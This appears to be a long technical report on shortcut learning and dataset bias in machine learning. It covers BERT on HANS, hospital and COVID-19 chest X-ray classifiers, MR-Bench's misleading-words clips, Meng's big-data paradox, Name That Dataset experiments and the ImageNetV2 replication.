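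None of the experiments used a large language model, so it is even less clear what they imply for large pretrained models, which learn from huge collections of general data before they are applied to a particular task. A feature that is hard to learn for a network starting from random coefficients, such as who did what to whom in a sentence, may already be easy for a pretrained one.

### Word overlap in language inference

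An early test of that hope used BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested it for a shortcut that no hypothesis-only baseline could find, because the shortcut requires comparing the two sentences. The shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. Two narrower versions require the hypothesis to be an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit of it. All three often give the right answer, but the broadest version wrongly predicts that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor".

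McCoy and colleagues counted how often each rule gives the right answer in the MultiNLI training set.

| Rule: the hypothesis consists of | Cases for | Cases against | Share for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the premise | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| An unbroken stretch of the premise | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| A complete grammatical unit | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

So the rules are about as reliable as the cue in the worked example. Even the 261 cases that contradict them are weak evidence against them, because in 133 the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, and a model could handle those with another shortcut about negation.

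McCoy and colleagues then built a shifted test called HANS, in which each rule gives the right answer half the time. They wrote ten sentence templates for each rule, five that agree with it and five that contradict it, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. The models had to decide only whether the premise entails the hypothesis, so random guessing scores 50%.

Four models trained on MultiNLI were almost always right on HANS when the answer was "entailment". When it was not, most of their scores were below 10%. A model that was guessing would have scored about 50%, so the low scores are good evidence that the models followed the overlap rules. BERT, which scored 84.1% on MultiNLI, did better than the others on some types of sentence, but it scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Crowdworkers scored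 76% on a sample of HANS and linguists scored 97%. The crowdworkers' errors were spread evenly over the two answers, so the overlap rules probably did not cause them.

Other tests had found that BERT could tell subjects from objects, so its failure probably didn't come from a lack of grammatical knowledge. Training on MultiNLI did little to make it use that knowledge. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, an increase of about 8%, BERT did very well on HANS. Its MultiNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so the improvement was barely visible on the ordinary test. The fix was also incomplete, because when the added data left out passive examples labeled "entailment" but kept similar ones labeled "non-entailment", BERT got all of the omitted kind wrong.

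HANS is now mainly of historical interest, because today's language models can handle much harder text than HANS contains. Users also usually give these models a task without training them on a benchmark's examples, so the models never learn MultiNLI's ratio of examples that support a shortcut to examples that contradict it. Any shortcut they use must come from another source, such as their general training data.

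### Hospitals in chest X-rays

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was marked on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans, but on only 1.2% of the NIH scans and 1.0% of the Indiana scans.

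Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai scans together scored 0.931 on new scans from the same two places and 0.815 on scans from Indiana. Tested on each source separately, it scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai scans and 0.733 on the NIH scans. The pooled score was higher because ranking Mount Sinai's patients above NIH's also raised it. Ranking scans by hospital alone, without using the image, scored 0.861.

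A second network, trained to name the hospital, was right on more than 99.9% of the scans from NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that mark the left or right side of the body helped, but covering them would not have removed the clue. In a sample of NIH scans divided into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per scan were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues drew groups of 10,000 patients from each of Mount Sinai and NIH and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When both had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on new scans from these two sources and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two sources and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 scans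 there showed pneumonia, but the gap between the two sources and Indiana clearly widened.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers built datasets with an even stronger link between source and diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced a typical one. Its 408 COVID-19-positive scans came from scientific publications and websites, and its 112,120 negative scans came from NIH. Any difference between the sources, such as the style of the side markers, predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Networks trained on this dataset lost half their predictive performance on scans from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Using simpler networks or a stricter definition of a positive case did not improve the results.

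DeGrave and colleagues also changed the suspected clues directly. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative scan, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the negative scan and fell for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the shoulder region to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, because patients were positioned differently in the two sources.

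However, testing at a new hospital did not expose every shortcut. The differences in positioning were present in both the first dataset and the Spanish one. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex in both, which would help wherever the disease is more common in one sex. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that signs of the disease itself accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

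Later X-ray models can also perform worse on new data. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 model had an AUC of 0.76 on scans collected up to February 2021, but 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, collected up to January 2022. This drop does not prove that the model used a shortcut, because the patients and the disease may also have changed.

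### Do scale and pretraining cure the problem?

Pretraining helps if it makes the intended feature easier to use. BERT's partial successes on HANS fit this idea, though BERT also differed from the other models in design. But the X-ray networks of Zech and DeGrave learned shortcuts despite being pretrained on ImageNet. Variety in the training data may matter as much as the amount. *Why Machine Learning Models Fail* (2024) studied models that had to find a new kind of object in a scene from one example, and found that their success depended mainly on the number of categories in the training data.

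Pretraining can also make a model favor one type of input. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder?*, examined models that combine a language model with video or sound. The language model has learned mostly from text, so it may rely more on the words than on the face and voice. Their benchmark, MR-Bench, contains 620 clips in which the words suggest one emotion and the clip as a whole shows the opposite. In one, a speaker says sarcastically that "there's no place I would rather be than here". The model only has to decide whether the speaker's sentiment is positive or negative.

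Seven models with access to video or sound, none of them trained on the task, scored between 13.2% and 32.7%, where random guessing would score 50%. These scores resemble the HANS results but should be interpreted differently because of how Wang and colleagues chose the clips. They had four language models identify the emotion in 1,474 candidate clips from the transcripts, and kept a clip only if at least three models got it wrong. This left 798 clips, of which human annotators confirmed 620. A model that relies on the words will score close to zero on these clips. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the four screening models, scored 5.5% from the transcripts. In an earlier version with a different screening method, a text-only model of the same size solved 45% of the English candidates.

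Chance is therefore a poor baseline here. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 3.1% from the transcripts and 28.7% from the full clips, so it made some use of the pictures and sound. A high score would not prove much either, since reversing every answer of the text-only Qwen2.5-7B gives 94.4% without any video. Although the benchmark was built to expose one shortcut, it contains a confound of its own. One of its seven sources supplied only negative clips and another mostly negative ones, so answering "negative" every time gives 61.9%.

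Comparing the same model on the same clips, with and without the transcript, is more informative. Wang and colleagues also included 280 clips in which the words are right but the face or gestures are misleading.

| Model | Misleading words: silent video | Misleading words: video and transcript | Misleading face: silent video | Misleading face: video and transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 67.7% | 21.6% | 60.7% | 98.9% |
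| LLaVA-OV-7B | 68.9% | 15.8% | 40.7% | 98.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.1% | 13.2% | 42.5% | 99.3% |

The models could often identify the emotion correctly from the silent video, but got it wrong when they were also given the words. The selection makes this effect look larger than it would be in ordinary video, but it cannot explain why adding the words turns a right answer into a wrong one.

Larger models did only slightly better. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 28.7% with 7 billion parameters (the coefficients that training adjusts) and 25.8% with 3 billion, a difference that could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues separately trained five systems built on language models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and found no consistent improvement with size. They also designed a training method to counter the problem, but its effect was modest. It reduced the error rate from 32.2% to 30.1% when misleading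 words were added to clips that a trained model had got right from sound and video alone.

These models are all small and openly available, so the results do not establish what the strongest models of 2026 would do. GPT-5.6 could exploit the clues in Ovcharov's law exam when it had no other information, but it would take paired tests like those in MR-Bench to show whether it uses clues even when it could do the task instead.

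### When a clue is good evidence

Calling a rule a shortcut involves a judgment about what the model is for. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". Cows usually do stand on grass, and people also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, although they cope much better than networks when those surroundings are missing. *Gradient Starvation* adds that ignoring weaker features may even protect a network from overfitting if the same feature is dominant in both training and use.

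The words in a video clip are usually good evidence too. Wang and colleagues analysed two Chinese datasets in which people had judged the words, the voice and the face separately. In 104 of 1,491 test clips (7%), the words were clearly wrong while the voice or face was right. A model that relies on the words therefore loses little accuracy on such data. A user with similar videos might reasonably accept that, but the model would be useless for detecting sarcasm.

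The hospital where a scan was taken is real evidence about whether the patient has pneumonia. Most of the Mount Sinai scans came from portable machines, which staff used for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and such patients are more likely to have the disease. But a doctor at Mount Sinai already knows where the patient is and needs information from the scan about this patient's lungs. If the model's prediction already includes the hospital's pneumonia rate, the doctor may count that rate twice.

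A clue can also match the diagnosis at every hospital and still be useless for making it. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many scans that show the condition therefore also show the tube, and a network may learn to detect the tube because it is easier to see. Such a network could pass tests at many new hospitals, but in an emergency department it would miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they haven't been treated yet and have no tube.

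## Why does random sampling from a source keep the source's bias?

Grass is some evidence of a cow, but photographs on the web can make it look like better evidence than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the cows people photograph are on grass and the other 40% are in barns, on roads or on beaches. People upload 90% of the pictures with grass, which look nicer, but only 20% of the others. The share of uploaded cows that stand on grass is then

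(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.54 / 0.62 ≈ 87%.

A researcher who downloads these photographs at random faces two kinds of error. Sampling error comes from chance and shrinks as the sample grows. With 100 downloads, the share on grass will usually be within about 7 percentage points of 87%, and with a million, within about 0.07 points. Selection bias is the 27-point gap between 87% and 60%, which arises because some pictures were more likely than others to reach the website. This gap does not depend on the number of downloads, so a bigger sample does not reduce it.

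A random test split has the same gap. A model that labels a picture "cow" whenever it contains grass will find 87% of the cows in any such test set, but only 60% of the cows that people photograph. In the earlier notation, D is the distribution of uploaded pictures, so the selection bias contributes to L_U − L_D.

A big sample does supply many of the rarer pictures, such as about 129,000 cows without grass in a million downloads. A researcher who knew the two upload rates could then weight each picture by one divided by its rate, which would turn the 54 and 8 back into 60 and 40. But nobody knows the upload rate for every combination of background, angle and lighting, and weighting can't recover a kind of picture that nobody uploads. ObjectNet instead controlled these features when the pictures were taken.

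### What a large biased sample is worth

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how the two kinds of error trade off. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that for any dataset

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the share of the population that the dataset records, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population. The remaining factor, ρ, is the correlation between a case's value and whether the dataset includes it. The equation is exact as long as the recorded values are correct. Random sampling from the whole population keeps ρ close to zero. Without such sampling, even a tiny ρ can cause a large error.

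Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. From a large survey, he estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for Donald Trump's vote, meaning that Trump's supporters were very slightly less likely to report their choice. If 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, answered such a survey, then f = 0.01, σ ≈ 0.5, and the error would be about 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points. The usual formula for a random sample of that size would give a margin of less than 0.1 points, so the large sample would make people more confident in a wrong estimate. A random sample of about 400 people would be as accurate.

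The same equation applies to the photographs of cows. If the million downloads come from a billion photographs that people took, the error is still 27 points even though ρ is less than 0.02.

COVID-19 vaccination was a rare case where large surveys could be checked against official counts. A survey run through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week from American adults, put vaccine uptake at 70% at the end of May 2021, when the true figure was 53%, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox Harvard researchers say* (2021). A Census Bureau survey was 14 points too high. In India, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37%, while a more carefully designed survey with 2,700 responses was also biased but had an average error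 of 14%.

Image datasets rarely allow such a check, because there is no official count of what the visual world contains.

### How a photograph gets into a dataset

*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) compared the contents of three large image collections. YFCC has 100 million pictures from Flickr, CC has 12 million captioned images from web pages, and DataComp has a billion images from Common Crawl, an archive of the web. YFCC leans towards outdoor scenes and groups of people, probably because Flickr's users share landscapes, trips and social events. CC and DataComp contain many advertisements, logos and product pictures, which are more common on web pages than on Flickr.

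Filters add their own bias. DataComp kept images that resembled those in ImageNet, which may be why its images contain the fewest different objects. It also favoured images that matched their captions according to CLIP, a model trained to pair images with text. Zeng and colleagues point out that this selects for certain kinds of image, such as those with writing in them.

The result also depends on what the person or program doing the filtering can see. ImageNet's makers searched Flickr and other sites for images of each class, then had workers look at them and decide which to keep. Shirali and Hardt (2025), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, tried to recreate the dataset without that second step. They searched LAION, a collection of 400 million web images, for captions that contained a class name and were close to its dictionary definition. This produced 822,000 images in 915 of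 the 1,000 classes. Models trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 percentage points lower on these images than on ImageNet.

The explanation that Shirali and Hardt propose is that a caption reveals little about a picture. If selection depends only on the caption, then

p(image | caption, selected) = p(image | caption),

so among the pictures with a given caption, odd angles and cluttered backgrounds stay as common as they were in the source. Workers who see the picture can prefer the typical-looking ones. Images within a class were indeed more alike in ImageNet than in the recreated set. When Shirali and Hardt searched LAION for captions resembling those of actual ImageNet pictures, the results were again more varied than ImageNet, so the original captions alone do not account for the difference.

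The new images do not seem to be harder in general, since CLIP's accuracy on the two sets differed by only about 2 points. That comparison may understate the new set's difficulty, because Shirali and Hardt used CLIP to choose the captions, and LAION's makers had already used it to filter the images. Shirali and Hardt's method also removes only the bias of the second step, so the bias in which images reach the web remains. Recht and colleagues' replication of ImageNet kept both steps.

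### Name That Dataset

If several datasets were fair samples of the same visual world, it should be hard to tell which one a picture came from. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, checked this with a test called Name That Dataset. They took 1,000 images from each of 12 popular datasets and trained simple classifiers to name the source from summaries of each image's colours, edges or layout. On new images, the best classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

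Some of this is expected, since one dataset shows household objects on a black background and others were meant to cover street scenes or single objects. To reduce such differences, Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only cars, cropped from the images in five datasets. The classifier still identified the source 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The cars in Caltech-101 were mostly shown from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often blocked the view of the cars in LabelMe.

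A recognisable source is a problem only if it affects what models learn, so they also trained a car classifier on each of six datasets and tested it on all six. The scores are average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images with a car above those without one. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one would score about 5 here.

| Training set | Tested on the same dataset | Average on the other five |
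|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 |
| PASCAL | 35.2 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 |
| Average | 53.4 | 27.5 |

A single row can mislead because some test sets are easier than others. The classifier trained on PASCAL, for example, scored higher on Caltech-101 (44.2) than on PASCAL itself. The averages in the last row avoid this problem because each test set counts equally in the same-dataset and cross-dataset averages. They show that performance roughly halved when classifiers were tested on datasets they weren't trained on. The near-perfect 96.9 on Caltech-101 was an especially poor predictor of performance on other datasets.

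Torralba and Efros argue that if every car in a dataset is a racing car seen from behind, no reasonable algorithm will learn from it that a family car seen from the side is also a car. Weak algorithms may still have been part of the problem, since they note that people also learn to see in a limited environment and cope well elsewhere.

### Four sources of bias

Torralba and Efros suspected four causes of dataset bias, including selection bias, capture bias and label bias. They use "selection bias" more narrowly than this report does, to mean that a dataset overrepresents certain kinds of picture, such as street scenes or the results of a keyword search. Capture bias comes from the habits of photographers, who usually put the object in the middle. When Torralba and Efros searched Google for "mug", almost all the mugs had the handle on the right. Label bias arises when annotators use different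 names for the same thing, such as "grass" and "lawn".

The last cause, negative-set bias, concerns the pictures that do not contain the object. Boats are nearly always on water, so a classifier can find them by detecting water unless the dataset also has many pictures of rivers and lakes without boats. Similarly, a dataset for recognising cows needs pictures of meadows without cows. Collecting only pictures of the target objects leaves these scenes out.

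To measure this bias, Torralba and Efros trained a car detector on each dataset and tested it twice on that dataset's cars, once with negatives (pictures without cars) from the same dataset and once with negatives from all six. With the mixed negatives, average precision fell from 67.6 to 53.8 on SUN09, from 62.4 to 51.3 on LabelMe and from 56.3 to 47.1 on PASCAL. The detectors evidently mistook some unfamiliar things for cars. ImageNet's score did not fall, which Torralba and Efros attribute to the variety of its negatives.

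Adding data from other sources to reduce bias may not improve a benchmark score. One estimate found that a LabelMe car example was worth only 0.26 of a PASCAL car example for improving a score on PASCAL. In *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012) trained one car classifier on four datasets together. It averaged 0.699 on their test sets, compared with 0.743 for classifiers trained only on the matching dataset.

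This does not mean that the pooled classifier was worse at recognising cars. The specialised classifiers shared the biases of their test sets, and the pooled one had to do without that advantage. Khosla and colleagues went on to split each classifier into a part common to all the datasets and a correction for each one,

wᵢ = w + Δᵢ,

where w holds the common coefficients and Δᵢ the adjustment for dataset i. On datasets left out of training, the common part beat simple pooling by 2.8% on average over five kinds of object. So modelling the bias helped, but not by much, and the method can only correct for biases on which the available datasets differ. If all of them show mugs with the handle on the right, the common part will learn that too.

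### The test on web-scale datasets

Datasets grew much larger over the following decade, partly to cover the world more evenly. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated Name That Dataset with YFCC, CC and DataComp. They trained a modern image network on a million pictures from each, and it identified the source of new pictures correctly 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. They also tested all 20 combinations of three datasets from a set of six large ones, and accuracy was above 80% in 16 of them and never below 62%. A network with only 7,000 parameters, far fewer than usual, still reached 72.4% on YFCC, CC and DataComp.

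For comparison, Liu and He drew three "datasets" at random from YFCC alone. Networks could memorise which picture belonged to which set if the sets were small, but on new pictures they were right about 33% of the time, as they would be by guessing. This control rules out that a network can tell any three sets of pictures apart.

Models still did best on the source they were trained on. These datasets have no common set of labels, so Liu and He trained networks to recognise altered copies of the same picture and compared their losses. On each of the six datasets, training on that dataset gave the lowest loss. Training on an equal mixture of all six, with no more pictures in total, always gave a higher loss than training on the matching dataset, but it gave the lowest average loss across the six. As with Khosla's cars, a developer who looked at only one test set would choose the narrower training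 data.

Text has the same problem. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) reports that a small language model could easily tell which web text collection a passage came from, even when the collections' makers had removed duplicates and low-quality pages in similar ways. People were much worse at this.

People were also poor at telling which dataset an image came from. Twenty researchers, with unlimited time to browse labelled examples, averaged 45.4%. The network was relying either on subtle differences in content or on something that people do not see. Liu and He tried to destroy technical traces, such as those left by file compression, by blurring the pictures, adding noise or distorting the colours. The network's accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%, and it was 68.4% even on pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. They concluded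 that the network had learned more than technical traces.

Zeng and colleagues tested this by reducing the pictures to one kind of information at a time. Their reference network, which they trained for less time, scored 82.0% on the same three datasets.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original picture | 82.0% |
| A map of which kind of object is where | 69.8% |
| A long caption written by a model | 66.1% |
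| A short caption written by a model | 63.8% |
| Boxes with the names of objects | 61.9% |
| A new picture generated from the short caption | 58.1% |
| The average colour of the picture | 48.5% |

Guessing would again give 33.3%. The caption result is the most informative, because captions contain no pixels and a classifier could still name the source from them about twice as often as chance.

### Did the bias test have a shortcut of its own?

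Saleknia and Sabokrou (April 2026) objected in *What Are We Really Measuring* that the high scores in Name That Dataset depend largely on the size of the pictures. Many DataComp images are around 100 pixels across, while 640 is common in CC. A picture's original size still affects it after all pictures are resized to the same dimensions for the network, usually 224 by 224 pixels. A program has to invent pixels to enlarge a small picture and merge them to shrink a large one. These operations leave different traces, which blurring or recolouring the picture afterwards may not remove.

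Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks to identify whether an image came from YFCC, CC or DataComp, and the networks scored 84–87%. They then gave the networks 1,000 computer-generated textures that depicted nothing. When the textures were 100 pixels wide before resizing, the networks assigned 75–83% of them to DataComp. When they were 640 pixels wide, the networks assigned 49–57% of them to CC. This is good evidence that the networks used the original image size, but the textures were unlike anything in the training data, and a network may rely less on size when an image contains other cues.

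In a second experiment, they shrank every picture to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224, so that the final resizing was the same for all. Accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%, still about twice the chance level. This drop may understate the effect of size, because some traces of the first resizing may have survived, or overstate it, because shrinking also removes real detail.

In the third experiment, Saleknia and Sabokrou resized each picture to 224 pixels and back, subtracted the original, and trained networks on the difference. These networks scored 88% to 89%, slightly better than networks trained on the pictures themselves. Saleknia and Sabokrou take this as proof that the traces of resizing are enough to identify a dataset. But the difference between a picture and a coarser copy also contains the outlines of objects, and Zeng and colleagues had reached 71% with rough outlines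 alone, so the experiment did not separate the traces from the content.

Saleknia and Sabokrou propose replacing the test with clustering. They represented each picture by the output of DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images, and had a program sort the pictures into three groups by similarity, without using their sources. The groups matched the three datasets for 46.95% of the pictures. Saleknia and Sabokrou call this near chance and conclude that most of the supposed bias in content vanishes.

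That conclusion goes too far. The result is almost 14 points above chance, and clustering finds only the largest differences among pictures, which need not be the differences between sources. If two datasets had equal numbers of cows and sheep, but one showed every animal on grass and the other showed every animal on sand, a program sorting the pictures into two groups might separate the cows from the sheep. Its groups would then match the sources only at the chance rate of 50%, even though the two datasets' backgrounds were completely different. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried from two to ten groups and the match stayed weak, but this doesn't rule out differences between sources that are unrelated to the pictures' main subjects.

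A classifier trained on the same DINOv2 descriptions, with the sources as labels, reached 66.9%. This score is not a clean measure of content either, because the descriptions still carried technical traces. When Saleknia and Sabokrou used software to sharpen and enlarge DataComp's pictures without changing what they showed, a classifier could tell the sharpened versions from the originals 76.6% of the time from their DINOv2 descriptions. Clustering did not pick up these traces and scored 50.0%.

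Zeng and colleagues' captions are better evidence. Saleknia and Sabokrou criticise that work for treating high accuracy as proof of a difference in content, but they did not repeat its caption experiment. The pictures generated from captions are even stronger evidence, because one program produced them all and the original sizes could not leave traces in their pixels. A classifier correctly identified their source 58.1% of the time. Size could still have had an indirect effect if the captioning model described small, blurry pictures differently from sharp ones, but this is unlikely to explain the whole 25-point margin over chance.

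Both sides also describe much the same differences between the sources. Among the pictures that the clustering matched correctly, Saleknia and Sabokrou found mostly people, clothes and interiors in CC, products and logos in DataComp, and landscapes, streets and vehicles in YFCC. The sources do select different content, but the 84.7% figure does not measure how much it differs. A network could also score well on Name That Dataset through a shortcut, by detecting a picture's size instead of what it showed. Even without the size clue, Saleknia and Sabokrou warn, the network could use the picture's shape or some other trace.

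Such traces can do harm even though they have nothing to do with content. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that widely used image models retain information about file compression and even the model of camera, and that this can affect which pictures they treat as similar. If a dataset took its pictures of cows from farmers' phones and its pictures of camels from travel agencies' websites, the camera and the compression would predict the animal, much as the hospital predicted pneumonia.

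## Does a new test set made by the same recipe give the same score?

Nobody expects a model to score the same on two datasets from different websites and photographers. A stricter test is to build a second dataset the same way as the first. Recht and colleagues did this for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes. Researchers had competed on both benchmarks for almost ten years, and many suspected that the models had become tuned to the particular pictures in the old test sets.

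### Repeating the recipe

For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues went back to Flickr and ran the same kinds of search for each class. They considered only pictures uploaded in about the same period as the originals, because things such as cars and mobile phones have changed a lot since the late 2000s. Workers on Mechanical Turk then looked at grids of 48 pictures for one class, with a definition based on the original instructions, and ticked the pictures that showed the object. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who ticked it is the picture's selection frequency.

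Each grid also included some original ImageNet pictures, so Recht and colleagues could measure how often the new workers selected those. For each class, they then drew ten new pictures with roughly the same distribution of selection frequencies as the originals. After checking by hand for wrong labels, they had 10,000 pictures, now known as ImageNetV2.

The new CIFAR-10 pictures came from Tiny Images, the larger collection that the original makers had used. Two of the researchers, both graduate students, did the labelling that students had done for the original set. The new set, CIFAR-10.1, has 2,000 pictures. Recht and colleagues kept both sets small in case the original makers had already used up the easier pictures.

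Every model scored lower on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. When an answer counted as correct if the right class was among the model's five best guesses, the best ImageNet model fell from 96% to 90%. The best entries in the 2013 and 2014 ImageNet competitions had scored 89% and 93% on the old pictures, so the drop equaled about five years of progress.

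### Overfitting, harder pictures or chance

Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

S′ is the new test set and D′ is the distribution it comes from. For PNASNet, the model with the highest original score, the left side is 0.171 − 0.278 = −0.107.

The adaptivity gap, L_S − L_D, comes from tuning models on the old test set. Researchers try many settings and keep those that score best, so part of the best score may be luck with those particular pictures. The distribution gap, L_D − L_D′, arises if the new pictures differ systematically from the old ones. The generalization gap, L_D′ − L_S′, comes from random variation in which pictures end up in the new set. With 10,000 pictures, this gap is very unlikely to exceed two points, so it can't explain an 11-point drop.

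The scores of a single model cannot separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap, because nobody can measure L_D directly. The pattern across many models is more informative. On ImageNet, a straight line fits the scores well:

acc_new = 1.11 × acc_orig − 20.2.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy according to the line | New accuracy measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 71.8% | 72.2% |
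| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 62.2% | 61.9% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 42.5% | 44.0% |

PNASNet's lead over AlexNet, a network from 2012, grew from 26.4 points on the old test pictures to 28.2 on the new ones. If half of the improvement since AlexNet had come from tuning to the old pictures, the lead would have shrunk to about 13 points. The rankings also hardly changed. PNASNet moved from first place to third, and AlexNet stayed in 64th. A slope above 1 means that later models, which had the most opportunity to overfit, lost fewer points than earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, the slope was 1.69.

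This is good evidence against overfitting that grew over the years. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that it does not rule out a loss that is the same for every model. Detecting such a loss would require a second test set that the original makers had split off at random and kept hidden, and they knew of none for either benchmark.

Nor does the slope prove that later models are more robust, because harder pictures could produce it by themselves. In a simple model that Recht and colleagues offer as an illustration, each picture has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If the difficulties in both test sets are normally distributed with the same spread but different averages, then

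Φ⁻¹(acc_new) = Φ⁻¹(acc_orig) − c,

with the same c for every classifier. Setting c to 0.34 turns PNASNet's 82.9% into 72.9% and AlexNet's 56.5% into 43.0%, both within about a point of the measured scores. The same increase in difficulty costs AlexNet more because its score is closer to the middle of the curve, where the curve is steepest.

### How noisy votes made the new pictures harder

Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates, changing only the selection rule, to see how much the choice of pictures matters.

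| Rule | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the originals' frequencies (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any picture with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers had checked the labels in all three sets, yet average accuracy differed by 14 points. That is roughly the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and similarly weak ones.

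The first row is puzzling, though, because the original pictures had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so ImageNetV2, at 0.73, should have been slightly easier. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced the problem to the small number of votes. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would select a picture, and the errors don't cancel out when researchers use these estimates to choose pictures.

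Suppose workers tick 20% of the candidates with probability 0.8 and the other 80% with probability 0.5. A clear picture, with a true frequency of 0.8, gets exactly 7 ticks from 10 workers with probability 120 × 0.8⁷ × 0.2³ ≈ 0.201. For a doubtful one, the probability is 120 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.117. The share of clear pictures among those with 7 ticks is therefore

(0.2 × 0.201) / (0.2 × 0.201 + 0.8 × 0.117) ≈ 30%,

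and the average true selection frequency of the pictures with 7 ticks is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59, not 0.7. Most of them are doubtful pictures that got lucky.

ImageNet's makers had already selected the old pictures. If 80% of them are clear, the same calculation gives those with 7 ticks an average of 0.76. Matching old and new pictures by their ticks would then pair old pictures averaging 0.76 with new ones averaging 0.59.

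More votes reduce the bias. In a simplified model by Engstrom and colleagues, a share

n / (n + α + β)

of the new set has the intended selection frequencies, and the rest looks like the unfiltered candidates. Here n is the number of workers per picture, while α and β describe how the candidates' true frequencies are spread. With α = β = 2, the intended share is 71% for 10 workers and 91% for 40.

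Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each picture in ImageNetV2 and in part of the original test set. The old pictures averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new ones were less clear. Both figures are higher than in the first study, probably because Engstrom and colleagues admitted only workers with a good record. The first study's votes also suggest that the new pictures were less clear. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five votes per picture instead of ten, the gap in accuracy widened from 12 points to 14.

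Correcting for the difference in selection frequency leaves an estimated 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the average 11.7 ± 1.0 point drop. The figure depends on the method. Weighting the new pictures by the 40 observed votes leaves 5.7 points, and a standard correction for the noise in those votes reduces this to 4.6. The 3.6 comes from fitting curves to the true frequencies. Even by the crudest method, the difference in selection frequency explains about half of the drop. The rest could come from overfitting, another difference between the pictures, or noise the correction misses, such as some workers ticking more readily than others.

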